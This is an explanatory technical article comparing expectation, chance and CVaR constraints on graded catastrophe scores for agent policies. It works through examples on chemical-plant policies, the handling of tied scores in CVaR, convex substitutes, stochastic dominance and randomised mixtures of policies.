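# Expectation, chance and CVaR constraints on graded catastrophe scores

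## What are the three ways of turning a judge's score into a safety requirement?

Expectation, chance and CVaR constraints limit the harm that an agent may risk while it pursues a goal. Each applies to a score that a judge gives to the agent's whole course of action, from 0 for no catastrophe to 1 for a certain or total one. Because outcomes depend partly on luck, an agent that follows the same rule can get a low score on one occasion and a high score on the next, so a safety requirement has to apply to the whole distribution of scores that the rule can produce. An expectation constraint limits the average of that distribution. A chance constraint limits the probability that the score reaches a threshold. A CVaR (conditional value at risk) constraint limits the average over the worst part of the distribution. The mathematics comes from operations research, finance and the theory of sequential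 decisions, and much of the recent work is in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act.

### Histories, policies and the judge

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant for a month. At every step it sets some valves and then receives new sensor readings. The history h is the full record of its observations and actions over the month. A policy π is a rule that gives the next action from the history so far. The rule can be randomised, giving a probability for each available action.

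A policy does not settle which history will occur, because pumps fail and the weather changes. Policy and environment together do fix a probability for every history. Suppose that the agent takes action a₁, observes o₁, takes a₂, observes o₂, and so on, and write μ for the environment's probabilities. Then

P^π(h) = π(a₁) · μ(o₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · μ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · …

The designer controls only the π factors. Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the same kind of product for what they call a trajectory. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, use "run" and "strategy" for history and policy. They also describe a mixture of policies, in which the agent draws one of several policies at random at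 the start and follows it throughout. The mixture's distribution over histories, which will be important later, is the weighted average of its members' distributions.

Each history h has a reward R(h) and a score S(h). The reward measures how well the agent did its job, for instance how much the plant produced. The score comes from the judge, a fixed function outside the agent that maps the finished history to a number between 0 and 1, where higher is worse. The same history always gets the same score, so S is random only because the history is random.

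A score of 0.3 means a 30% chance that the history contains a catastrophe on the probability reading, and harm of 0.3 on a scale where 1 is total catastrophe on the severity reading. The arithmetic below is the same for both, but the same limit gives a different safety guarantee under each.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer point out that sequential decision problems differ from finance, where most of the theory of risk measures developed. An investor who changes a portfolio changes the loss function but not the market, which is the underlying random process. In a sequential decision problem, the function that scores a run is fixed, and the designer searches for a random process that scores well.

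### One problem, three conditions

All three requirements fit one template:

maximise E^π[R] over policies π, subject to a condition on the distribution of S under π.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (Prashanth and Fu, 2022) uses this form with the sign of the reward reversed, minimising an expected cost while keeping a risk measure at or below an acceptable level. One could instead include risk in the objective, with a parameter that sets how much it counts. Prashanth and Fu note that an explicit limit may be more intuitive in many applications.

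A policy that meets the condition is feasible, and an optimal policy has the highest expected reward among the feasible ones. If the limit is tighter than anything the agent can achieve in its environment, no policy is feasible. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a feasible policy exists, as does most of the theory.

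The expectation constraint uses a single number, d:

E[S] ≤ d.

To check it, multiply each history's score by its probability, add up the products and compare the total with d.

The chance constraint needs two numbers, a threshold τ and a tolerance δ:

P(S ≥ τ) ≤ δ.

The threshold τ determines which scores count as too high, and the tolerance δ is the largest acceptable probability of getting one. Prashanth and Fu give the example of a commuter who wants the trip to take less than an hour on at least 99% of days, so τ is one hour and δ is 1%.

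The CVaR constraint also takes two numbers, a fraction α and a limit κ:

CVaR_α(S) ≤ κ.

The CVaR constraint requires the average score over the worst (highest-scoring) fraction α of histories to be at most κ, with each history weighted by its probability. With α = 0.05 and κ = 0.2, the worst 5% of histories may average at most 0.2.

### VaR and CVaR when many histories share a score

Making "the worst fraction α" exact takes some care, and it starts from value at risk, or VaR. Imagine all the histories in order from the highest score to the lowest, each taking up a width equal to its probability. Walk along the line from the bad end until you have covered a width of α. The score at that point is the VaR. In symbols,

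VaR_α(S) = the smallest score z for which P(S > z) ≤ α.

If the walk ends exactly on the border between two scores, this definition takes the lower one, which doesn't affect CVaR. A limit on VaR is a form of chance constraint, not a fourth kind of requirement. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) treats the two as equivalent because, by definition, VaR_δ(S) ≤ τ holds exactly when P(S > τ) ≤ δ. The chance constraint above differs from this one only in how it treats histories that score exactly τ.

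CVaR is the average score over the stretch already walked. The stretch often ends partway through a large group of histories with the same score, and then only part of that group belongs in the average. With v for VaR_α(S), the definition is

CVaR_α(S) = (1/α) · [ total from scores above v + (α − P(S > v)) · v ],

where "total from scores above v" means the sum of probability times score over all histories with S(h) > v. Those histories may fill less than the fraction α. The second term makes up the shortfall with histories that score exactly v, and takes no more of them than it needs. Křetínský and Meggendorfer give the same formula in mirror image, for payoffs where low is bad.

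Suppose that a policy leads to a score of 1 in 4% of histories and to 0 in the remaining 96%, and set α = 0.05. The average score is 0.04. The probability of reaching the threshold is also 0.04, for any τ above 0. Since only 4% of histories score above 0, and 4% is less than 5%, the VaR is 0. The worst 5% of histories consists of the 4% that score 1 and a further 1% that score 0, so

CVaR = (0.04 · 1 + 0.01 · 0) / 0.05 = 0.8.

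Two shortcuts give the wrong value. Averaging over every history with a score at or above the VaR gives 0.04, because the VaR is 0 and so every history is included. Averaging only over histories with scores strictly above the VaR gives 1. Sarykalin and colleagues call these quantities lower and upper CVaR, and show that the true CVaR is a weighted average of VaR and upper CVaR. In the example, a fifth of the tail consists of histories that score exactly the VaR, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the CVaR is 0.2 · 0 + 0.8 · 1 = 0.8.

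The first shortcut is common in published work. Prashanth and Fu define CVaR that way, and so did Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, which introduced the method. The definition is correct if no single loss has positive probability, as Rockafellar and Uryasev explicitly assumed. A judge's scores will rarely meet that assumption, because most histories of a reasonably safe agent will score exactly 0, and a judge that uses a ten-point scale will give many histories the same score.

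Křetínský and Meggendorfer give an example in which half of the runs have payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the other half have a payoff of exactly 2, and low payoffs are bad. The worst three quarters of runs should average 1. A formula that counts the whole group at 2 but still divides by three quarters gives 5/3, which is more than the average over all runs, 5/4. Its result also falls as the tail widens to include better runs, although the true average rises.

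The same care applies to any finite sample. Sarykalin and colleagues give an example with six equally likely losses and a tail of 5/12, which is two and a half losses. The two largest losses each get a weight of 2/5, and the third largest gets 1/5. Likewise, the worst 5% of 30 scored histories is one and a half histories, so the worst gets a weight of 2/3 and the next worst gets 1/3.

Comparing the policy above, A, with a second policy, B, shows how the measures diverge when scores can fall between 0 and 1. Policy B leads to a score of 1 in 1% of histories, 0.5 in 3%, 0.1 in 15% and 0 in 81%. Its worst 5% of histories are the 1% that score 1, the 3% that score 0.5 and a further 1% that score 0.1, so its CVaR is (0.01 + 0.015 + 0.001) / 0.05 = 0.52.

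| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, E[S] | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| P(S ≥ 0.5) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| P(S ≥ 0.9) | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| VaR at α = 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.52 |

No limit on the average score can separate these two policies, and neither can a chance constraint with its threshold at 0.5. A chance constraint with its threshold at 0.9 favours B, as does CVaR. VaR favours A, because the 4% of histories in which A gets the maximum score all lie beyond the quantile that VaR measures.

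### Where the three forms come from

The expectation constraint is the standard form in constrained Markov decision processes, a framework that Kushwaha and colleagues credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. A Markov decision process is a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs, such as delay in a network or damage to a machine, and requires the expected total of each to stay under a limit:

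E[ Σ γ^t · c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d,

where c is the cost of action a_t in state s_t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later costs. These costs build up step by step. A judge's score belongs to the history as a whole and need not be a sum over its steps, so the expectation constraint on S keeps Altman's form of limit and drops the assumption about how the cost arises.

Chance constraints are older. Prashanth and Fu trace them to a 1958 paper by Abraham Charnes and colleagues, including William Cooper, who were working on optimisation under uncertainty. Engineers adopted these constraints, which suit problems with a clear failure event, such as a robot hitting an obstacle.

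CVaR comes from portfolio management. Rockafellar and Uryasev proposed it as a replacement for VaR, which banks already used, and their main contribution was a way to compute it as the minimum of a simple function. They acknowledged similar measures in earlier work on optimisation under uncertainty, including one called "integrated chance constraints". *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) added their treatment of ties and covers the discrete distributions that come from scenarios and finite samples. CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk, tail VaR or expected tail loss.

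Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, extended chance and CVaR constraints to reinforcement learning by applying them to the total cost of a run. Montenegro and colleagues give the usual reason for going beyond expectations. They write that in safety-critical settings the expected cost may be an unreliable measure of safe behaviour, that chance constraints have their own difficulties, and that risk measures such as CVaR strike a balance between the two. This explains the interest in CVaR but doesn't show that it works better.

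### Notation in the literature

The meaning of α varies between papers. Here it is the worst fraction of outcomes, so a small α means a narrow tail, and higher scores are worse. Many authors instead use α for the confidence level, which is one minus this fraction, and some measure payoffs, so their bad tail is the low one.

| Source | Setting for a CVaR over the worst 5% | Bad end |
|---|---|---|
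| Sarykalin and colleagues | α = 0.95 | high loss |
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | β = 0.95 (α is a loss threshold) | high loss |
| Prashanth and Fu | α = 0.95 (in chance constraints, α is the tolerance) | high cost |
| Chow and colleagues | α = 0.95 (in chance constraints, α is a cost threshold) | high cost |
| Křetínský and Meggendorfer | p = 0.05 | low payoff |

Chow and colleagues are the easiest to misread, because α and β swap roles between their CVaR problem and their chance-constrained one, and because they describe CVaR as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses but give a formula that divides by 1 − α. Translating from Křetínský and Meggendorfer means taking 1 − S as the payoff, so an upper limit of κ on the CVaR of the score becomes a lower limit of 1 − κ on the CVaR of the payoff.

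Confusing the tail fraction with the confidence level can turn a strict CVaR requirement into a lax one. If a program takes a confidence level and someone enters 0.05, meaning the worst 5% of histories, it averages over the worst 95% instead. For policy A, it then returns 0.04 / 0.95, or about 0.042, and the policy passes a limit of 0.1. The CVaR over the worst 5% is 0.8, so the policy should fail by a wide margin.

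## When do the three requirements agree, and what does each guarantee about the others?

If a judge only ever answers yes or no, the choice between the three requirements makes almost no difference. Suppose that S(h) is 1 when the history contains a catastrophe and 0 when it doesn't, and write p for the probability of a 1 under the policy. The average score is then p. The probability of reaching τ is also p, for any τ above 0. If p is at least α, the worst fraction α of histories consists entirely of 1s. If p is smaller, all the 1s fall within the worst fraction and 0s make up the rest. So

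E[S] = p,  P(S ≥ τ) = p,  CVaR_α(S) = min(1, p/α).

All three constraints are therefore limits on p. An expectation constraint requires p ≤ d, a chance constraint requires p ≤ δ, and a CVaR constraint requires p ≤ ακ if κ is below 1. (Every policy meets a CVaR limit of κ = 1.) For example, requiring the worst 5% of histories to have an average score of at most 0.2 limits the catastrophe probability to 1%. The constraint E[S] ≤ 0.01 does the same, so it gives the same feasible policies and the same optimal ones.

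Zhang and Weng (2021) use this equivalence in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* when they list the constraints their learning method accepts. They write the probability of reaching a bad state as an expected cost, with a cost of 1 for a bad state and 0 otherwise. They leave this cost undiscounted, since discounting would make a late catastrophe count for less than an early one.

The same argument applies to any judge with only two possible scores, such as 0.1 and 0.7, and to a designer who rounds a graded score to yes or no before setting a limit. Any of the three constraints on the rounded score acts on the original score as a chance constraint with τ at the rounding point.

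### What one limit implies about the others

The three requirements are not equivalent when scores are graded. But because the scores still lie between 0 and 1, a limit on one measure implies some limit on the others, often a loose one.

Histories that score at least τ contribute at least τ · P(S ≥ τ) to the average, and no history contributes less than 0. Hence

P(S ≥ τ) ≤ E[S]/τ,

which is Markov's inequality. If the average is 0.04, at most 8% of histories can score 0.5 or more. A policy that scores exactly 0.5 in 8% of histories and 0 in the rest reaches this bound, so the average alone can't support a better one.

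A chance constraint says much less about the average. A policy that scores 0.49 in every history never reaches a threshold of 0.5, yet its average is 0.49. In general, histories below the threshold score less than τ and the others score at most 1, so

E[S] ≤ τ + (1 − τ) · P(S ≥ τ).

If τ = 0.5 and at most 2% of histories reach it, the expected score is at most 0.51. Reducing the 2% can lower this bound by at most 0.01, because it never falls below τ.

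Several chance constraints together can bound the average score more tightly than one alone. The average equals the area under the curve of P(S ≥ t) as t runs from 0 to 1, and each constraint caps the curve from its threshold onwards. Suppose at most 10% of histories may reach 0.1, at most 2% may reach 0.5 and at most 0.5% may reach 0.9. Then the average is at most 0.1 + 0.4 · 0.1 + 0.4 · 0.02 + 0.1 · 0.005, or about 0.15. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, describes such a series of thresholds as a staircase.

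CVaR and the average bound each other from both sides:

E[S] ≤ CVaR_α(S) ≤ E[S]/α.

The left half holds because the worst part of a distribution can't have a lower average than the whole. The right half holds because the tail contributes α · CVaR_α(S) to the overall average and the remaining histories contribute at least 0. With an average of 0.04 and α = 0.05, the CVaR can lie anywhere from 0.04 to 0.8. It is 0.04 if every history scores 0.04, and 0.8 for policy A from the previous section, which scores 1 in 4% of histories and 0 in the rest. Policy A would pass a limit of 0.2 on the average but fail the same limit on CVaR. A CVaR of at most 0.2 guarantees an average of at most 0.2, but no tighter bound, since every history might score exactly 0.2.

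A limit on CVaR also restricts how often the score can reach a high threshold. If CVaR_α(S) ≤ κ, then for any τ above κ,

P(S ≥ τ) ≤ ακ/τ.

If the histories scoring at least τ filled the whole tail, for a threshold τ above κ, the CVaR would be at least τ and so exceed its limit. These histories therefore fill only part of the tail. They contribute at least τ · P(S ≥ τ) to the tail's total, which is at most ακ, so P(S ≥ τ) is at most ακ/τ. With α = 0.05 and κ = 0.2, at most 2% of histories can score 0.5 or more, and at most about 1.1% can score 0.9 or more. There is no guarantee for thresholds at or below 0.2, because the policy with a constant score of 0.2 meets the CVaR limit even though all its histories reach those thresholds.

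The converse also fails, because a policy can meet the chance constraint and still have a high CVaR. If 2% of histories score 1 and the rest score just under 0.5, the policy meets a 2% limit on the chance of reaching 0.5. But its CVaR over the worst 5% of histories is almost (0.02 · 1 + 0.03 · 0.5) / 0.05 = 0.7.

The table below collects the guarantees for one choice of limits.

| The policy meets | E[S] is at most | P(S ≥ 0.5) is at most | CVaR over the worst 5% is at most |
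|---|---|---|---|
| E[S] ≤ 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| P(S ≥ 0.5) ≤ 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| CVaR ≤ 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

All three limits give the same protection against scores of 0.5 or more, but they differ in what else they allow. The CVaR constraint permits an average score 20 times as high as the expectation constraint does. This accommodates an agent whose ordinary work always gets a slightly positive score, but it also allows low-level harm in every history. The chance constraint is even looser for scores below 0.5, and it treats scores of 0.5 and 1 the same in the 2% of histories that may reach 0.5 or more.

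Rockafellar calls expectation constraints "generally ridiculous" for requirements such as the safety of a structure, and asks who would be satisfied if such a requirement held only on average. In his setting, however, costs can be negative, so good outcomes can offset arbitrarily bad ones. A judge's score can't fall below 0, so an average of at most 0.01 rules out a catastrophe probability above 1%. His objection is therefore much weaker when d is very small, but it still holds for a limit like 0.2, which a policy can meet with a score of 1 in a fifth of all histories. He also objects that a chance constraint's confidence level alone doesn't show whether a violation is an inconvenience or a disaster, and this applies equally to a judge's scores.

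### A line, a step and a hinge

The differences have a simple source. Each constraint limits the average of some function of the score, and the functions have different shapes.

| Constraint | Function of the score s | Limit on its average |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | s (a straight line) | d |
| Chance | 1 if s ≥ τ, otherwise 0 (a step) | δ |
| CVaR | s − η if s > η, otherwise 0 (a hinge) | α(κ − η), for some η |

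Suppose that a change in the policy raises the score by 0.1 in 1% of histories. On the line, this raises the expected penalty by 0.001, whatever the starting score. On a step at 0.5, the expected penalty doesn't change if the scores go from 0.2 to 0.3 or from 0.9 to 1, but it rises by 0.01 if they go from 0.45 to 0.55. On a hinge at 0.5, it doesn't change if the scores go from 0.2 to 0.3, and it rises by 0.001 if they go from 0.9 to 1.

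The hinge comes from the formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev found for CVaR. Write (x)+ for x when x is positive and for 0 otherwise. Then

CVaR_α(S) = min over η of { η + E[(S − η)+]/α }.

Raising η by a small amount ε adds ε to the first term and removes about ε · P(S > η)/α from the second. That lowers the sum as long as more than a fraction α of histories score above η. The minimum therefore lies at the VaR, the point where this stops being true. With v for the VaR, the sum becomes

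v + [ total from scores above v − P(S > v) · v ]/α,

which rearranges into the definition of CVaR in the previous section, including its treatment of tied scores.

Policy B scores 1 in 1% of histories, 0.5 in 3%, 0.1 in 15% and 0 in the rest. With α = 0.05, the expression in curly brackets is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 at η = 0, 0.5 + 0.005/0.05 = 0.6 at η = 0.5, and 0.1 + 0.021/0.05 = 0.52 at η = 0.1. The VaR is 0.1, and the CVaR is 0.52 because no other η gives a lower value. When several values of η tie for the minimum, they form an interval, and the VaR is its left end. Rockafellar points out that statisticians already used a closely related minimisation, due to Koenker and Bassett, to estimate quantiles. They were interested in where the minimum lay and paid little attention to its value.

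The CVaR is the smallest value that η + E[(S − η)+]/α can take, which it takes at η = VaR. The CVaR is therefore at most κ exactly when the expression is at most κ for some η. Chow and colleagues use this argument to replace the CVaR constraint on a policy's total cost with a constraint on the policy and η together. A designer fixes d, τ and δ for the line and the step in advance, but the position of the hinge, η, depends on the policy.

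CVaR is the ordinary average when α = 1. Křetínský and Meggendorfer define it at α = 0 as the worst case, which for a judge's score means the highest score that has any real chance of occurring. Varying α therefore covers the range from an expectation constraint to a ban on bad outcomes. Very small values of α need caution. According to the lecture slides in Stanford's *Chance Constrained Optimization*, a confidence level of 0.999 is meaningless unless one is sure about the tails of the distribution. A CVaR over the worst 0.1% depends on those tails even more.

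### CVaR as a safe stand-in for a chance constraint

People often use CVaR when they want a chance constraint, because chance constraints are hard to optimise under. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) gives two reasons. Simulation may be the only way to check the constraint, and it takes too much computation when the tolerance is small. The set of acceptable decisions may also not be convex, so a decision halfway between two acceptable ones may be unacceptable. Nemirovski and Shapiro therefore looked for a convex substitute that is also safe, meaning that any decision that meets the substitute also meets the original constraint.

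Their construction puts a convex curve above the step. Let ψ be a function that is never negative, never decreases, is convex, equals 1 at 0 and exceeds 1 to the right of 0. For any positive number t, the value ψ((s − τ)/t) is then at least 1 when s ≥ τ and at least 0 otherwise, so it is never below the step. Taking averages gives

P(S ≥ τ) ≤ E[ψ((S − τ)/t)].

If the right-hand side is at most δ for some t, the chance constraint holds. A lower curve ψ makes a tighter substitute, so the question is how low ψ can go. A convex function lies above its tangent lines, so ψ(z) is at least 1 + az, where a is its slope just to the right of 0. It is also at least 0. The lowest candidate is therefore the larger of 1 + az and 0, and since t can absorb the factor a, the best choice is (1 + z)+. This is a hinge. With η = τ − t, the condition becomes

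E[(S − η)+] ≤ δ(τ − η),

which is the CVaR constraint with tail fraction δ and limit τ. So the tightest substitute of this kind for P(S ≥ τ) ≤ δ is CVaR_δ(S) ≤ τ. There is one exception at the boundary. A policy that scores exactly τ in every history meets the CVaR limit and reaches the threshold every time. Nemirovski and Shapiro avoid the problem by counting only outcomes strictly above the threshold.

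Markov's inequality is the member of the same family with η fixed at 0. It gives the condition E[S] ≤ δτ, which for a 5% limit at a threshold of 0.5 means an average score of at most 0.025. The CVaR constraint lets η vary, so many more policies meet it, including one that scores 0.3 in every history. Some policies that meet the chance constraint still fail the CVaR constraint, such as A and B, which both meet the 5% limit but have a CVaR above 0.5.

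A looser curve is sometimes more practical. Nemirovski and Shapiro note that it is unclear how to compute the average of the hinge efficiently, even when the outcome is a simple sum of independent random terms. They use an exponential curve to get what they call the Bernstein approximation, which is easier to compute in such cases.

CVaR is the tightest substitute only among those built from the average of a single convex curve. *ALSO-X and ALSO-X+* (2020) presents a search procedure that outperforms the CVaR substitute under two stated assumptions. The procedure sets a target for the objective, finds the decision with the smallest average hinge penalty that meets the target, and checks that decision against the chance constraint itself. A binary search adjusts the target, and the repeated solving can make the procedure slower than CVaR. *ALSO-X#* (2023) studies problems where the probability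 distribution is itself uncertain. It reports that ALSO-X does better than CVaR under one standard model of that uncertainty if the ordinary constraints leave a convex set of decisions, but that CVaR can do better if the set is discrete.

Some of the motivation is also weaker for policies. Nemirovski and Shapiro wanted convexity for decisions like the investor's, which change the losses but not their probabilities. For a mixture of policies, the probability of reaching τ is the weighted average of its members' probabilities.

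### Bounds on the whole distribution

A staircase with a step at every possible threshold controls the entire distribution of scores. The limits have to come from somewhere, and one source is a reference policy whose behaviour people already accept. The requirement on the new policy π is then

P^π(S ≥ t) ≤ P^ref(S ≥ t) for every t from 0 to 1.

This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance. By convention the larger quantity dominates, so the reference's scores dominate the new policy's. Equivalently, for every α, VaR_α is no higher under π than under the reference.

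None of the three measures can then exceed its value under the reference. For the probability of reaching a threshold, this holds by definition. The average is the area under the curve of P(S ≥ t), and π's curve is never above the reference's. By Acerbi's formula, which Rockafellar gives, CVaR_α is the average of VaR_u over all u from 0 to α, and each VaR_u is no higher under π.

Some plausible measures of risk lack this property. Engineers commonly add a safety margin of several standard deviations to the average. With a margin of two standard deviations, a policy that scores 1 in every history gets 1 + 2 · 0 = 1. A policy that scores 1 in half of its histories and 0 in the other half gets 0.5 + 2 · 0.5 = 1.5, so it looks worse than certain catastrophe. Rockafellar rejects the method for this kind of failure.

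Dominance is a demanding condition that leaves many pairs of policies unranked. Suppose policy A scores at least 0.1 in 4% of histories and policy B does so in 19%, but A scores at least 0.9 in 4% and B in 1%. Neither policy's scores dominate the other's. A dominance requirement with A as the reference would therefore reject B, even though B causes total catastrophe a quarter as often. The guarantee is also relative to the reference, so if the reference causes a catastrophe in 4% of histories, the new policy may do so as well.

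Spectral risk measures are less demanding. A measure of this kind is a weighted average of the scores at every position in the distribution, with weights that never decrease towards the bad end:

ρ(S) = ∫₀¹ w(u) · VaR_u(S) du,

where u is the position counted from the worst history, and the weights w(u) are never negative, never increase with u and add up to 1. The average gives every position the same weight. CVaR_α gives a weight of 1/α to the worst fraction α and none to the rest. VaR puts all its weight on a single position and none on the worse ones beyond it, so it isn't a spectral measure.

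*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) lists several weightings between the average and CVaR. One is the power family, with w(u) = (1 + λ)(1 − u)^λ. When λ is a whole number, the resulting measure is the expected highest score among λ + 1 independent runs of the policy. The two policies compare as follows.

| Measure | Weight at position u | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
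| Average | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Expected higher score of 2 runs | 2(1 − u) | 0.078 | 0.076 |
| Expected highest score of 20 runs | 20(1 − u)¹⁹ | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | 20 up to u = 0.05, then 0 | 0.8 | 0.52 |

B is never worse than A on any spectral measure. A spectral measure never gives a worse outcome less weight than a better one, and any such weighting is a mix of weightings that each cover some worst fraction evenly. Every spectral measure is therefore a weighted average of CVaRs. For a policy with an average of 0.04, the CVaR can't exceed 1 or 0.04/α, and A reaches the lower of these limits at every α. A designer who cares only about spectral measures can therefore prefer B without choosing a tail fraction, but one who wants few histories to reach 0.1 should still prefer A.

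The rule that worse positions never get less weight also determines how pooling the scores of several agents affects a measure. Suppose two independent chemical plants each follow policy A, and the score for the pair is the average of the two. Over the worst 5%, each plant alone has a VaR of 0. The chance that at least one plant has a catastrophe is 7.8%, so the pair has a VaR of 0.5 and fails a VaR limit of 0.1 that each plant meets alone. CVaR falls from 0.8 for each plant to about 0.52 for the pair. Spectral measures never penalise this kind of pooling, which is part of what the finance literature calls coherence.

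Chittepu and colleagues turned dominance into a training constraint and tested it on language models. The "RLHF" in their title stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between responses. A separate cost model serves as the judge, scoring how harmful each response is. Exact dominance is hard to train for, so they add up the amounts by which the new policy's cost is lower than the reference's at each position in the distribution. Training has to keep this total, G, above a chosen margin.

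G ignores the positions where the new policy is worse. If L is the total of those losses, then, as Chittepu and colleagues show,

ρ(S) under the reference − ρ(S) under the new policy = G − L,

with G and L weighted in the same way as ρ. Take A as the reference and B as the new policy, with equal weights. B scores 0.5 lower over 3% of positions and 0.1 higher over 15%, so G and L are both 0.015. B would pass a required margin of 0.01, although it has the same average as A and its scores are not dominated by A's. With the CVaR weights, G is 0.3 and L is 0.02, and the difference of 0.28 is the gap between the two CVaRs.

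Spectral risk is therefore guaranteed to be lower by the full margin only if L is zero. Chittepu and colleagues state this condition and report that L typically approached zero as training converged in their training runs, but the constraint does not enforce this. Someone who needs the guarantee would have to measure L for the finished policy or limit it directly.

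## Which policy wins under each requirement?

Suppose the operator of the chemical plant can choose among four policies. Policy A, from the earlier examples, earns a reward of 10 and scores 1 in 4% of histories and 0 in the rest. Policy B earns 9 and scores 0.3 in every history. Policy C earns 7 and scores 0.15 in 10% of histories and 0 in the rest. Policy D leaves the plant switched off, so its reward and score are both 0. The limits are 0.05 on the average score, 1% on the probability of a score of 0.5 or more, and 0.2 on the CVaR over the worst 5% of histories.

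| Policy | Reward | E[S] | P(S ≥ 0.5) | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| B | 9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 7 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.15 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit | | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Optimal policy | | A | B | C |

The best policy is A under the expectation constraint, B under the chance constraint and C under the CVaR constraint. C and D meet all three limits, but A meets only the expectation limit and B meets only the chance limit. Which of A and B is more dangerous also depends on the measure, since B's average score is 7.5 times A's but its CVaR is little more than a third of A's.

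### What each constraint misses

The expectation constraint accepts A because a 4% chance of the maximum score adds no more to the average than a score of 0.04 in every history would. Křetínský and Meggendorfer count this among the main disadvantages of expectations, which don't show how bad the bad cases are. They write that adding the standard deviation doesn't solve the problem, because it measures the overall spread and doesn't focus on the bad cases.

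B passes the chance constraint because its score never reaches 0.5, and scores below that threshold don't count toward the constraint. Whether a constant score of 0.3 is tolerable depends on whether the score measures probability or severity, but B passes the chance constraint in both cases.

CVaR does not measure scores outside the tail. C's worst 5% of histories all score 0.15, and they come from a group that makes up 10% of its histories. If the other 90% also scored 0.15, the CVaR would stay at 0.15 while the average rose tenfold, from 0.015 to 0.15. C would remain optimal under the CVaR constraint, but its average would now be three times the limit set by the expectation constraint.

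Limiting the worst possible score might avoid these gaps, but it can rule out a policy because of one very unlikely outcome. A limit of 0.2 also selects C. If C had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring 1, however, its CVaR would rise by less than 0.00002, but its worst score would jump to 1, and only the idle policy D would meet the limit. Křetínský and Meggendorfer call worst-case analysis unreasonably pessimistic when outcomes are random, since it covers even events of probability zero, such as a fair coin that never lands heads.

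The gaps matter more when the agent can adjust how much harm it does. Suppose it can choose between steady harm, which scores x in every history, and rare harm, which scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The three constraints allow the following amounts of each.

| Kind of harm | E[S] ≤ 0.05 | P(S ≥ 0.5) ≤ 0.01 | CVaR ≤ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, score x | x up to 0.05 | x below 0.5 | x up to 0.2 |
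| Rare, probability p | p up to 0.05 | p up to 0.01 | p up to 0.01 |

If more harm brings more reward, the optimal policy is at the end of one of these ranges. For rare total catastrophe, the chance and CVaR constraints are equally strict, and five times as strict as the expectation constraint. For steady harm, the expectation constraint is the strictest, and the chance constraint allows almost ten times as much harm. Under the chance constraint there may be no optimal policy, because the agent can always gain a little by moving x closer to 0.5.

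### Moving the limits

In all three cases, the winning policy depends as much on the numbers in the constraint as on its type, as the ranges below show.

| Optimal policy | Limit d on E[S] | Threshold τ, with δ = 0.01 | Limit κ on CVaR, with α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 or more | never | 0.8 or more |
| B | never | above 0.3 | from 0.3 to just under 0.8 |
| C | from 0.015 to just under 0.04 | above 0.15, up to 0.3 | from 0.15 to just under 0.3 |
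| D | below 0.015 | up to 0.15 | below 0.15 |

Lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.25 rules out B, because all its histories then cross the threshold. C becomes optimal, and the reward falls from 9 to 7. Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.9 changes nothing, since no policy scores between those values. With a tolerance of δ = 0.04, A meets the chance constraint and wins at every τ above 0.

B can't win under any expectation constraint, because A has a higher reward and, with its lower average score, meets every limit that B meets. But B wins under a CVaR limit of 0.4, so choosing CVaR over an expectation constraint doesn't by itself protect against steady harm.

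The tail fraction α can also change which policy is optimal. When α is at least 0.04, A's CVaR is 0.04/α, which falls as the tail widens to include more harmless histories. At α = 0.2 it is exactly 0.2, so keeping κ at 0.2 but widening the tail from 5% to 20% switches the optimal policy from C to A. Widening the tail doesn't lower B's CVaR, because all of B's histories have the same score.

### Choosing a policy by lot

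The operator can also use a mixture of policies. The mixture's expected reward, average score and probability of reaching τ are weighted averages of its members' values.

The chance constraint allows at most 1% of histories to reach the threshold. B never reaches it, and A reaches it in 4% of histories. A mixture of 25% A and 75% B reaches it in exactly 1% and earns 0.25 · 10 + 0.75 · 9 = 9.25, more than B's 9.

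Mixing policies doesn't help under the expectation constraint with d = 0.05, because A meets the limit and has the highest reward of the four. At d = 0.03, the operator does better by using A 60% of the time and C 40%, which gives an average score of exactly 0.03 and a reward of 8.8. The best single policy that meets this limit is C, with a reward of 7.

Each of these mixtures needs only two policies. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its probability of reaching τ on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis. Mixing two policies gives the points on the straight line between them, and mixing more fills in the area that the points enclose. The best reward for a given tolerance lies on the upper edge of this area, where every point is on a line between two policies. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016) reports more generally that, in a finite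 Markov decision process with K constraints, an initial random choice among K + 1 alternatives is enough for an optimal result, and extends this to continuous problems.

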